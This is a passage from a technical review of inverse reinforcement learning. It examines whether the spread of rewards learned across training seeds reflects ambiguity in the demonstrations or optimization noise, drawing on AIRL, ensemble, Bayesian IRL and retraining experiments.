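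The split doesn't identify the cause of every failure. One of the three policies trained on reward 3 was poor, which could be bad luck or could mean that the reward is hard to learn from. Even equivalent rewards can differ in how easy they are to learn from, and Sapora and colleagues used this by searching for a shaping term that made retraining faster. On Ant, adding that term to their learned reward gave a score thousands of points above the GAIL-style baseline's. Retraining a few policies on the true reward, with the same algorithm and number of steps, would show how much variation to expect even from a perfect reward.

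### Retraining on rewards from demonstrations

Experiments on rewards learned from demonstrations seldom have a nested design, and many report no spread. In Fu and colleagues' altered maze, policies trained on AIRL's state-only reward had a mean return of −8.8 over five runs, close to the −8.5 for the true reward. The state-action reward gave −31.2, slightly worse than reusing GAIL's original policy (−29.9). A gap this large probably isn't due to the choice of seeds, but the result doesn't always hold, since Gleave and colleagues failed to get a good state-only reward in a similar maze.

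Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020), in *f-IRL*, designed a method to learn rewards that can be used to retrain policies. It keeps the reward network separate from the discriminator, which only estimates how much more often the demonstrator visits each state than the policy does. The method then raises the reward of trajectories that spend more time in states the policy visits too rarely. Using rewards learned from a single demonstration, they retrained policies from scratch and divided the policies' returns by the demonstrator's.

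| Method | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f-IRL | 0.93 | 0.88 | 1.02 | 0.82 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| AIRL | not tested | not tested | −0.03 | not tested |

AIRL's result is weak evidence about retraining because its original policy had already failed, with a ratio of 0.19 on HalfCheetah and almost zero on the other robots. Ni and colleagues had rebuilt AIRL with SAC, which led to poor rewards in the later comparison of PPO and SAC.

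They also repeated Fu and colleagues' test with the disabled ant, where f-IRL's reward led to a return of 141.1, compared with 130.3 for AIRL and 315.5 for the true reward. The AIRL and true-reward figures match Fu and colleagues' to the decimal, so they were presumably copied from that paper. (The score listed for GAIL, −29.9, matches the one from Fu and colleagues' maze, not their ant.) Since the policies came from different learning algorithms, the 11-point lead isn't evidence that f-IRL's reward transfers better.

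BC-IRL goes further by including the new policy's learning in the objective. In each cycle, the program updates the policy on the current reward, measures how far the policy's actions are from the demonstrator's, and works backwards through the update to find the change in the reward that would have brought them closer. Szot and colleagues tested it on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a target. The demonstrations covered targets in a cube 0.2 metres wide, and the new policies had to reach targets in wider cubes. The table shows success rates.

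| Width of the cube | New policy on BC-IRL's reward | New policy on AIRL's reward | AIRL's original policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.96 ± 0.04 | 0.89 ± 0.01 |
| 0.40 m | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.94 ± 0.03 | 0.57 ± 0.03 |
| 0.55 m | 0.76 ± 0.16 | 0.34 ± 0.01 | 0.38 ± 0.04 |

In the 0.40-metre cube, AIRL's reward was much more useful than its policy. In the widest cube the reward no longer helped, and the spread of 0.01 suggests that every run failed to about the same extent. Longer retraining might have fixed some of these policies, as it did in the plane.

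Retraining can also reveal improvements that don't show up in the original policies. *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (2024) adds a penalty meant to make the reward hold across varied demonstrations. The penalty had no significant effect on policies during adversarial training, but it helped new policies trained on the finished rewards. However, when the rewards were learned by maximum-entropy IRL, no method produced a new policy that got the ant to move.

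### Why five networks did better than one

McKinney and colleagues also tested averaging, again with rewards learned from preferences. In their 20 × 20 gridworld, a wall with a narrow gap separates an inside half from an outside half, and the agent earns its reward by staying inside. Over 20 seeds, they compared a single reward network with an *ensemble* that averages five networks, each trained on a different random resample of the comparisons.

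The original policies did about equally well with a single network and with the ensemble. With a single network, some new policies did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. With the ensemble, every new policy did at least as well as its original. McKinney and colleagues calculated the new policies exactly instead of training them, so the differences came from the rewards and not from bad luck in reinforcement learning.

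The original policies rarely went outside, so the comparisons hardly constrained the reward there. A network still outputs a reward for every cell, and in a few outside cells that reward was higher than in any cell inside. A policy optimized from scratch goes straight to such a cell, whereas the original policy could do well without ever finding one.

A rough model shows why averaging helps so much. Suppose that the learned reward inside is 2, and that each of the 200 outside cells gets an independent random value with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A single network has a 99% chance of giving at least one outside cell more than 2. Averaging five networks reduces the standard deviation to 0.45, and the chance drops below 0.1%. Real networks give similar values to neighbouring cells, so the difference between one network and five would be smaller. But optimization favours the highest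 value, so even a modest reduction in random error can prevent many failures.

### What averaging preserves and what it removes

For IRL there is an obvious worry about averaging. Two runs may return very different rewards from the same equivalence class, and it isn't obvious that a mixture of them still belongs to it. It does. If run i returns R + γΦᵢ(s′) − Φᵢ(s), the average over the runs is

R + γΦ̄(s′) − Φ̄(s)

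where Φ̄ is the average of the potentials. This is R with a different shaping term. The same holds for state-action rewards in the environment of the demonstrations. In the two-state example, averaging the rewards with v(y) = 0 and v(y) = 10 gives the one with v(y) = 5, which predicts the same 9-to-1 preference. More generally, if one policy earns the highest possible return under every reward in a set, it also does so under their average.

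The rewards should be put on a common scale before averaging, or the run with the largest numbers will dominate. McKinney and colleagues normalized each network's output separately before averaging. With IRL, this can give rewards the wrong weights, because shaping inflates a reward's standard deviation. In the two-state example, the standard deviations are 1.1 for v(y) = 0 and 6.0 for v(y) = 10, so dividing by them would give the second reward only 15% of the weight, although both are equally good. Removing the shaping with EPIC's canonicalization before rescaling would avoid this.

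Some alternatives to the average are unsafe for the same reason. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which isn't about IRL, compares its own method with two cautious ways of combining rewards from several noisy judges of a language model's answers. One takes the lowest reward, and the other subtracts the standard deviation from the mean. The paper's own method was more robust than either. Applied to IRL, these cautious methods can penalize harmless shaping. For example, the two-state rewards with v(y) = 20 and v(y) = −20 both send the agent to y. Their minimum is −18.1 for switching from x to y, −2.3 for staying in x and −2.1 for staying in y, so an agent that starts in x does best to stay there. The average of the two rewards still sends it to y.

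How much averaging improves accuracy depends on whether the runs make the same errors. Suppose that each run's reward has correlation ρ with the true reward, that any two runs correlate at r, and that all rewards are on the same scale. The average of K runs then correlates with the true reward at

ρ / √(r + (1 − r)/K)

| Correlation between runs | One run | Average of five | Average of very many |
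|---|---|---|---|
| 0.44 (unrelated errors) | 0.66 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.70 |

For standard AIRL on the road-crossing task, Kim and colleagues found a between-run correlation of 0.847. At that level, two separate five-run averages would correlate at about 0.97, but averaging five runs would raise the correlation with the true reward by only 7%, whatever its value for a single run. An average over seeds can therefore be much less accurate than its reproducibility suggests.

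There is little direct evidence on ensembles in IRL. Sapora and colleagues trained five discriminators with five policies and averaged the discriminators' outputs to get the reward. They also kept all past rollouts for training and occasionally restarted the policies from random weights, so that the discriminators' training data continued to include the mistakes policies make early in training. New policies trained on the resulting reward did much better than those trained on the baseline's reward, but the comparison doesn't show how much averaging contributed.

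In their ensemble, as in McKinney and colleagues', the policy also trained on the average reward while the individual rewards were still being learned. If the average was too high for some behavior, the policy could try that behavior and produce the data needed to correct it. Finished rewards from separate runs aren't corrected this way, so averaging them may work less well.

*Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a method that learns a distribution of rewards in one run. The paper does not claim to recover a unique true reward, and it notes that the distribution depends on the chosen prior and on the family of distributions the method can represent. The width of the distribution therefore need not match the spread between seeds, and a second run could return a different distribution.

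No form of averaging can supply information that all the runs lack. If no demonstration shows what happens beyond a certain point, the reward learned there is an extrapolation in every run, and runs with the same network design may extrapolate in similar ways. Demonstrations from well-chosen environments can supply the missing information. Villin and colleagues prove a bound on the number of demonstrations their method of selecting environments needs to learn a reward that transfers to any dynamics. The bound's rate doesn't worsen as the number of available environments grows.

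Gui and Doshi (2025), in *Inversely Learning Transferable Rewards via Abstracted States*, also use demonstrations from at least two environments, but look for what the environments have in common. In their example, two ants have different pairs of legs disabled. One shared network compresses both ants' states into a few numbers, a separate network for each ant reconstructs the original states from them, and the reward can depend only on the compressed numbers. Ideally, these numbers describe the torso, which moves similarly whichever legs work. Gui and Doshi report that rewards learned this way trained successful policies in unseen environments. They also say that AIRL's claims of transfer lack theoretical guarantees, which overlooks Fu and colleagues' theorem for state-only rewards. But that theorem applies only at the global optimum, and averaging several runs that fell short of it in the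 same way would not reach it.

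## Is the spread ambiguity or optimization noise?

Two runs on the same demonstrations can learn different rewards because the data are consistent with both, or because at least one run stopped short of the best fit. The remedy depends on which explanation is right. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) makes a similar distinction between identifiability problems and estimation problems.

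### What each explanation predicts

In a small, known environment the split is exact. Cao and colleagues' formula assigns every reward one soft-optimal policy π and one value function v:

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

If two runs differ only in v, they explain the demonstrations equally well. If they differ in π, one usually explains them better. Suppose two runs return these rewards in the two-state example, where the demonstrator heads for y with probability 0.9:

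| | x, switch | x, stay | y, stay | y, switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | −0.105 | −2.303 | −0.105 | −2.303 |
| Run 2 | −9.288 | −1.386 | 0.712 | 8.614 |

Run 1 has v = 0 in both states and the correct policy, which heads for y with probability 0.9. Solving the environment for run 2's reward gives v(y) = 10 and a policy that heads for y with probability 0.75. The difference in v is ambiguity, and the difference in policy is optimization noise. A typical set of 100 demonstrated choices is about 1,400 times as probable under run 1 as under run 2. With only ten choices the ratio is about 2, so a real difference in fit can be almost undetectable in a small dataset.

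Large environments rarely allow such an exact calculation, but six tests can stand in for it:

| Test | Result that favours ambiguity | Result that favours noise |
|---|---|---|
| Remove shaping and scale | the distance almost disappears | a clear distance remains |
| Compare runs with equal fit | they still disagree | they agree better than runs with unequal fit |
| Solve a small problem exactly | runs scatter within the exact class of solutions | runs land outside it |
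| Compare checkpoints within a run | the reward settles, but seeds still differ | the reward and its fit keep changing |
| Split by visited and unvisited states | disagreement is mostly where data are missing | disagreement is also large where data are plentiful |
| Add demonstrations or environments | the spread shrinks | the spread stays |

No published study appears to have applied all six to one set of runs. Several experiments do supply parts of them.

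### Removing shaping and scale

If the rewards learned in two runs differ only by shaping and scale, a suitable EPIC or STARC distance between them is zero, apart from estimation error. A larger distance means that shaping and scale can't fully explain the difference, though the rewards may still differ harmlessly in states that the demonstrator avoids. Researchers have measured these distances between learned rewards and the true reward, but seem not to have published them for rewards learned from different seeds.

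Two rewards that differ only by shaping and scaling have the same EPIC distance from the true reward. The wide spread of Mone and colleagues' distances on the simulated hopper therefore cannot come from shaping or scaling.

Kim and colleagues' road experiments include an unplanned version of the test. Without the shaping term Φ, AIRL's reward is f, which equals the logarithm of the demonstrator's action probabilities if training reaches its ideal end point. Converged runs should then return the same reward wherever the data determine those probabilities. If freedom to shape were the main cause of the spread, removing Φ should bring the correlation between runs close to 1. On the highway, the correlation rose only from 0.833 to 0.854, based on one pair of runs per driver for each version. The correlation for SC-AIRL, which also omits Φ, stayed well below 1 on both tasks.

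Shaping therefore probably explains little of the spread in those two versions. The same argument suggests that the runs had not reached the ideal end point. SC-AIRL's reward should have favoured waiting wherever participants waited more often than they moved up, but with every seed it favoured moving up there too. The reward network may have been too small, the discriminator may not have caught up, or data preparation may have shifted the action frequencies. Whatever the cause, it affected every seed, so the agreement between seeds partly reflects a common error.

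### Comparing runs that fit equally well

A researcher can test this by freezing each learned reward, computing its soft-optimal policy and measuring the probability that policy assigns to held-out demonstrations. If runs fit the demonstrations equally well but their rewards still disagree, that would suggest ambiguity. Optimization noise is the more likely cause if pairs of runs agree better as their fits become more equal.

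Accuracy is too coarse to show whether the seeds fit equally well. SC-AIRL's accuracy on held-out crossing maps was nearly the same for all three seeds, between 0.643 and 0.651, but its negative log-likelihood, where lower is better, ranged from 1.549 to 1.594 per step. For a participant with the median 362 held-out states, that gap adds up to 16, so the recorded choices would be about ten million times as probable under the best seed as under the worst. The fits are therefore not equal, although the evidence is weaker than this ratio implies because neighbouring steps resemble each other.

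Standard AIRL's likelihoods reveal a larger problem. The table gives the mean negative log-likelihood on held-out data, with the range across runs in brackets.

| Model | Crossing | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 0.95 (0.94–0.96) | 0.62 (0.61–0.62) |
| SC-AIRL | 1.58 (1.55–1.59) | 1.51 (1.44–1.58) |
| Equal probability for all five actions | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| Standard AIRL | 15.67 (14.94–16.81) | 4.42 (4.39–4.46) |

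Behavioural cloning copies the recorded actions directly, so it shows roughly how well a policy at AIRL's ideal end point could do. Scored by the probability it gave to people's actions, standard AIRL did far worse than guessing. It chose the right action in 55% of crossing steps but gave almost no probability to many of the other actions people took. All its seeds fitted poorly, and many more rewards fit poorly than fit well, so the seeds' similar scores are weak evidence of ambiguity.

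These scores measure the policies trained alongside the rewards. A policy trained fully on a frozen reward might score higher, but nobody has reported such scores for these runs.

In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues trained IQ-Learn on demonstrations of the Atari game Pong. Across seeds, its mean return was 20.0 out of a possible 21, with a standard error of 0.2. The log-likelihood of held-out expert actions averaged −12.4, with a standard error of 2.3. The seeds played about equally well but differed much more in how well they predicted the expert's actions.

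### Solving a small problem exactly

For a grid with a few dozen states, a program can compute the best-fitting policy exactly, and the formula above then gives every reward that fits equally well. One could run deep IRL several times on the same demonstrations and check whether each learned reward is in that set. Splitting each learned reward into π and v would show how much of the spread comes from ambiguity and how much from optimization noise.

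Cao and colleagues' search from six random starts covers the ambiguity half of this experiment. It shows that good optimization can find a near-correct policy without recovering the true reward, but it doesn't include adversarial training.

The closest evidence for optimization noise is *DERAIL* (2020), a suite of small tasks that each isolate one ability of a reward-learning or imitation-learning algorithm. Its experiments confirmed that performance is highly sensitive to implementation details. Two implementations that receive the same demonstrations face the same ambiguity, so a difference in their performance on the original task suggests that training is the cause. But the suite compares only performance and doesn't measure how far apart the learned rewards are.

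### Comparing checkpoints within one run

A converged run's reward should stop changing. If its late checkpoints differ from each other about as much as different seeds do, the seeds may differ only because each run stopped at an arbitrary moment. The fit at each checkpoint also matters, because random batches can move a reward through its equivalence class without changing the fit, and that movement is ambiguity rather than optimization noise.

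Gleave and colleagues came close to running this test. They found that AIRL's PointMaze rewards improved unsteadily during training, and they trained new policies on the reward checkpoints, which came from one seed per method. The new policies' regret rose and fell with the learned reward's distance from the true reward.

If AIRL's reward had changed only within the equivalence class, the regret would have stayed the same, apart from differences in how easy the rewards were to learn from. The checkpoints therefore differed mostly in quality, which favours optimization noise over ambiguity. But the experiment used only one seed per method, so it can't show whether rewards vary as much within a run as they do between runs.

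### Separating visited from unvisited states

Missing data should make the learned rewards differ between runs mainly in states that the demonstrator avoids. But in Kim and colleagues' runs on the crossing task, the rewards differed even on the training states, all of which the participants had visited, so unvisited states cannot explain that part of the spread.

Even for a visited state, however, the data may be incomplete. Each state consists of 113 numbers, so exact repeats must be rare, and the data usually include only one of the five possible actions for a given state. The network has to estimate the value of the other four from similar states. Kim and colleagues pooled all five actions, but comparing runs separately on common and rare actions would show whether the disagreement comes mainly from actions that people seldom took.

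Disagreement between runs about the reward in unvisited states can also be optimization noise. The demonstrations limit how high that reward can be, because the demonstrator would have taken a detour to reach a state if its reward were high enough to justify one. They leave the reward ambiguous only among values too low to justify the detour. A run that learns a higher value therefore fits the demonstrations badly. Adversarial training may miss this error because its policy never reached the state, whereas an exact solver would find the state and reveal the poor fit.

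The errors in PointMaze also occurred where AIRL had plenty of data from expert demonstrations. Its state-only reward was almost as far from the true reward on the expert's transitions as on random ones.

### Adding demonstrations or environments

More demonstrations from the same environment should reduce disagreement between runs about preferences that the data only weakly determine. They cannot remove differences due to reward shaping, but adding a second environment can if it meets Rolland and colleagues' rank condition. If neither change reduces the spread, optimization noise becomes the more likely explanation.

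Changing the data also changes training, which complicates the test. A larger dataset is harder for a discriminator to memorize, so it may reduce noise as well as ambiguity. Two environments may be harder to train on than one, and the extra noise could hide a reduction in ambiguity. A researcher would need to measure the fit at every step to tell these effects apart.

Nobody seems to have measured the spread of deep IRL rewards in this way. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) offers a loose comparison from robots that learn a policy directly from demonstrations, without a reward. Four seeds of the model π0.5 succeeded in 3, 9, 3 and 6 of ten trials after 50 demonstrations, and in 1, 3, 4 and 7 after 200. The spread did not visibly shrink with four times as much data.

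Ten trials are too few for precise comparisons. The paper finds no overall difference between the π0.5 models, and one checkpoint of another method succeeded in 7 trials at first but only 2 when retested. But after training on 200 demonstrations, the four π0.5 seeds failed to start the task in 8, 7, 4 and 0 trials, which is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.001). At least one difference between seeds therefore remained with the larger dataset.

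### Why adversarial training blurs the line

All of these tests are easier to interpret if we can tell whether a run has finished. In adversarial training, the learning signal disappears once the policy behaves like the demonstrator and the discriminator outputs one half. Any part of the reward that hasn't settled by then can stay unsettled. *RILe* (2024) describes AIRL's reward as tightly coupled to the discriminator's learning process for a related reason: the reward is trained through the discriminator's loss.

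The division of f between the reward and the shaping term is one thing that can remain unsettled. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) regards this division, and not the discovery of the advantage, as the discriminator's real burden. The loss depends only on their sum. Suppose that f has to rise from 0 to 2.2 for some transition, and that each gradient step raises the reward and the shaping term equally:

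| Starting reward and shaping term | Final reward and shaping term |
|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 1.1 and 1.1 |
| 1 and −1 | 2.1 and 0.1 |

Both runs end with the correct f, but the initial difference between the two parts remains. The demonstrations don't determine how f is split here, so the split depends on the starting weights. In real networks, the same weights affect many states, so the order of the batches and rollouts also affects the result.

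Such dependence need not produce a large spread. In all three seeds of standard AIRL on the crossing task, the shaping term's median share of the variance of f was between 35% and 44%. The runs may have started with similarly small weights and followed similar paths.

The learned reward also depends on how quickly the policy stops making a mistake. In the corridor, suppose the demonstrator never steps left from cell C. The discriminator can learn to penalize that step only while the policy still takes it. Let each update lower f for stepping left by 0.1 × π × D, where π is the policy's probability of stepping left and D is the discriminator's output. Two runs start with f = 0 and π = 0.3. If π halves every 10 updates, f ends near −0.4. If π halves every 20 updates, f ends near −0.7, because the policy steps left more often during training and the discriminator has more of those steps to learn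 from.

The difference between the seeds is optimization noise, because the data contain no steps to the left and the lower value therefore fits them better. It would look like ambiguity, since further training changes almost nothing in either run and the checkpoints would look settled. A run that has stopped changing has not necessarily found the best fit.

The theory of adversarial training is of limited help in telling ambiguity from optimization noise. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) points out that AIRL's policy update doesn't match the objective of any known adversarial formulation, and derives a non-adversarial justification for the update instead. Fu and colleagues' recovery theorem applies only at the optimum, so it doesn't describe the reward a run returns before reaching it.

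A method that doesn't alternate between reward and policy updates could show how much the optimization path affects the learned reward. Chen and colleagues blame this alternation for instability, and their method, LFIRL, trains its parts in sequence. Once its Q function is fixed, the loss for V has a single minimum in each state, and a fixed rule then chooses the offset. The Q network can still vary with the seed, but no changing policy feeds back into it. If LFIRL's rewards agreed much better between seeds than AIRL's on the same data, the alternation would be a likely cause of the difference. The offset rule would also contribute, so shaping should be removed before the comparison. Chen and colleagues did not report how well LFIRL's rewards agreed between runs.

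### Bayesian IRL as a reference for ambiguity

Bayesian IRL replaces the single best reward with a probability distribution over rewards. It starts from a *prior*, the plausibility of each reward before any data, and multiplies it by the probability of the demonstrations under that reward. Rescaling the product gives the *posterior*. The width of an accurately computed posterior shows how much uncertainty the demonstrations leave, without any noise from unfinished training, but it also depends on the prior and the assumed model of the demonstrator.

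Bajgar and colleagues computed such posteriors for 100 random grids of 64 cells. Each grid had five demonstrations of five steps, which covered at most 25 of its cells. They drew 5,000 rewards from each posterior with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which samples rewards in proportion to their probability. The 90% intervals contained the true reward in 89% of cells, so their width was about right.

The remaining uncertainty was large enough to affect decisions. Rewards are scaled so that the best policy for the true reward earns 100 under that reward. That policy earned an average of 64 over the posterior, while a policy chosen to maximize the posterior's average reward earned 112. Over the worst tenth of the posterior's outcomes, the first policy averaged −4 and the second averaged 60. The first policy crossed cells that the demonstrations had not shown to be safe.

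A researcher could run deep IRL many times on these 25 steps and compare the spread of the learned rewards in each cell with the posterior's width. Both methods would need to use the same demonstrator model and the same restrictions on the reward. A spread much wider than the posterior would then suggest optimization noise. Bajgar and colleagues trained an ensemble of IQ-Learn networks to see whether ensembling alone gives comparable benefits, but they compared policies and predictions, not the spread of the rewards.

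### Why the spread between seeds is not a posterior

Related work often treats separately trained networks as samples from a posterior. For example, *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) gives each network in an ensemble of environment models equal probability and measures uncertainty by how much the networks disagree. For learned rewards, this method can overstate or understate the uncertainty.

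Suppose a reward consists of two numbers, u and w, and the demonstrator's choices depend on u but not on w. Each number has a normal prior with a standard deviation of 1, and the data are 25 noisy readings of u, each with a standard deviation of 1.

| | Standard deviation of the posterior | Spread of fully converged runs |
|---|---|---|
| u | 0.20 | 0 |
| w | 1 | the spread of the initial values |

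Every converged run finds the same best-fitting u, although 25 readings leave some uncertainty about it. The data don't constrain w, so it stays at its starting value. If the program draws starting values with a standard deviation of 0.1, the spread across runs understates the uncertainty in w by a factor of ten. Weight decay would shrink w to zero in every run and remove the spread, even though the demonstrations would be no more informative about w. Stopping early would add spread to u that is unrelated to the posterior.

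In this simple case, changing the training procedure can make the runs' results follow the posterior exactly. Each run adds fresh noise to the readings, and a penalty of the right strength pulls its result towards its own random draw from the prior. For deep networks the match would only be approximate.

Bayesian methods that rely on rough approximations need checking too. AVRIL, an older method, learns a distribution of rewards but ties it to a single Q function, and so to a single policy. In Bajgar and colleagues' grids, its 90% intervals contained the true reward in only 52% of cells. Depending on one hyperparameter, the posterior could revert to the prior or shrink almost to a point. A narrow distribution from such a method is therefore poor evidence that little ambiguity remains.

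### How much noise comes from training the policy?

Half of the adversarial loop is ordinary reinforcement learning. When the reward is fixed, ambiguity about it cannot make runs differ, so experiments with a fixed reward show how much noise policy training can produce by itself. In *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021) trained a standard agent to control simulated robots from camera images, using 40 seeds on each of five tasks chosen for their high variance. On a walking task, most runs learned well but a few never started to learn, and these runs caused most of the variance.

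To test whether some runs failed because of an unlucky start, Bjorck and colleagues created ten combinations of initial network weights and early experience. They began two runs from each, with independent randomness afterwards. The scores of paired runs barely correlated, so the start could not explain the failures.

The failures came from the policy's output. The tanh function squeezes each action into the range from −1 to 1. If its input becomes very large, the action sticks near one end of the range, and the gradient becomes too small for the policy to learn. Bjorck and colleagues mainly addressed this by rescaling the features before the last layer to a fixed length and penalizing large outputs. They also added some early training of the image features. Across the five tasks, the mean standard deviation fell from 181 to 82 while the mean score rose from 405 to 594. On the walking task,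 the standard deviation fell from 350 to 6. With two further changes for tasks with rare rewards, the standard deviation fell more than threefold on average across 21 tasks.

Noise of this kind is therefore large but often avoidable. Making the same changes to AIRL's policy would be another way to tell ambiguity from noise, because they leave the demonstrations and the form of the reward alone. If the learned rewards then agreed better, noise had probably been making them differ. Bjorck and colleagues studied one type of agent with tanh outputs, and other agents may fail for other reasons. For example, Kim and colleagues' pedestrians and drivers choose from five discrete actions, so this fault cannot occur there in the same form.

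The finding about shared starts may not apply to reward networks. A policy has to move far from its initial weights to score well, but a reward network can keep its initial outputs wherever the data don't affect them. Repeating the paired-start experiment with reward networks would help test this. If a shared start made the learned rewards much more alike, a likely cause of the spread would be ambiguity, with the initial weights determining which of the rewards that fit the data is learned.

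*Why2Speak* (2026) also found large noise under a fixed reward. It trained policies on two reward objectives, with three seeds each, and measured how strongly their behaviour depended on a factor that the experimenters perturbed. The results were +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 under one objective, and +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063 under the other. Changing the seed could therefore shift this measure more than changing the reward.

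### Weighing the two explanations

The case for ambiguity rests on the identifiability theorems and on small, controlled examples such as Cao and colleagues' search. Kim and colleagues' results are weaker evidence for it than their accuracies suggest. Accuracy was almost the same for every seed, and the rewards correlated at about 0.8, but the likelihoods show that the fits were unequal and often poor. Removing the shaping term also did little to make the rewards more similar.

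The evidence for optimization noise is stronger where the differences between runs are large. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that if the demonstrator is soft-optimal and its policy is fully known, the remaining ambiguity cannot change how policies rank in the original environment. But new policies trained on AIRL's PointMaze rewards failed even in the original environment. Gleave and colleagues also kept only the best of five AIRL runs because of the method's high variance, which implies that the runs produced policies of unequal quality. Their checkpoints and the likelihoods in Pong also suggest noise.

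A mixture of ambiguity and optimization noise fits the evidence better than either alone, and their effects probably multiply. Near the best fit, the loss rises by about κd²/2 when the reward moves a distance d, where κ is the curvature in that direction. A run that stops with a loss ε above the minimum can therefore end up as far as √(2ε/κ) from the best-fitting reward. With ε = 0.001, that distance is 0.04 if κ = 1 but 1.4 if κ = 0.001. The same shortfall in training can thus produce a reward difference 32 times as large in directions that the demonstrations barely constrain. Better optimization would shrink this difference by reducing ε, and more informative demonstrations would do so by raising κ, so assigning a fixed percentage of it to either cause would be misleading.

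In the road experiments, the spread most likely comes from noise acting on preferences that the data determine only weakly, with shaping contributing less. In PointMaze, poor training is the better explanation for the failed rewards. Neither explanation necessarily applies to a method that optimizes well but leaves the reward's form unrestricted, because its runs could all fit the data perfectly and still return different rewards.
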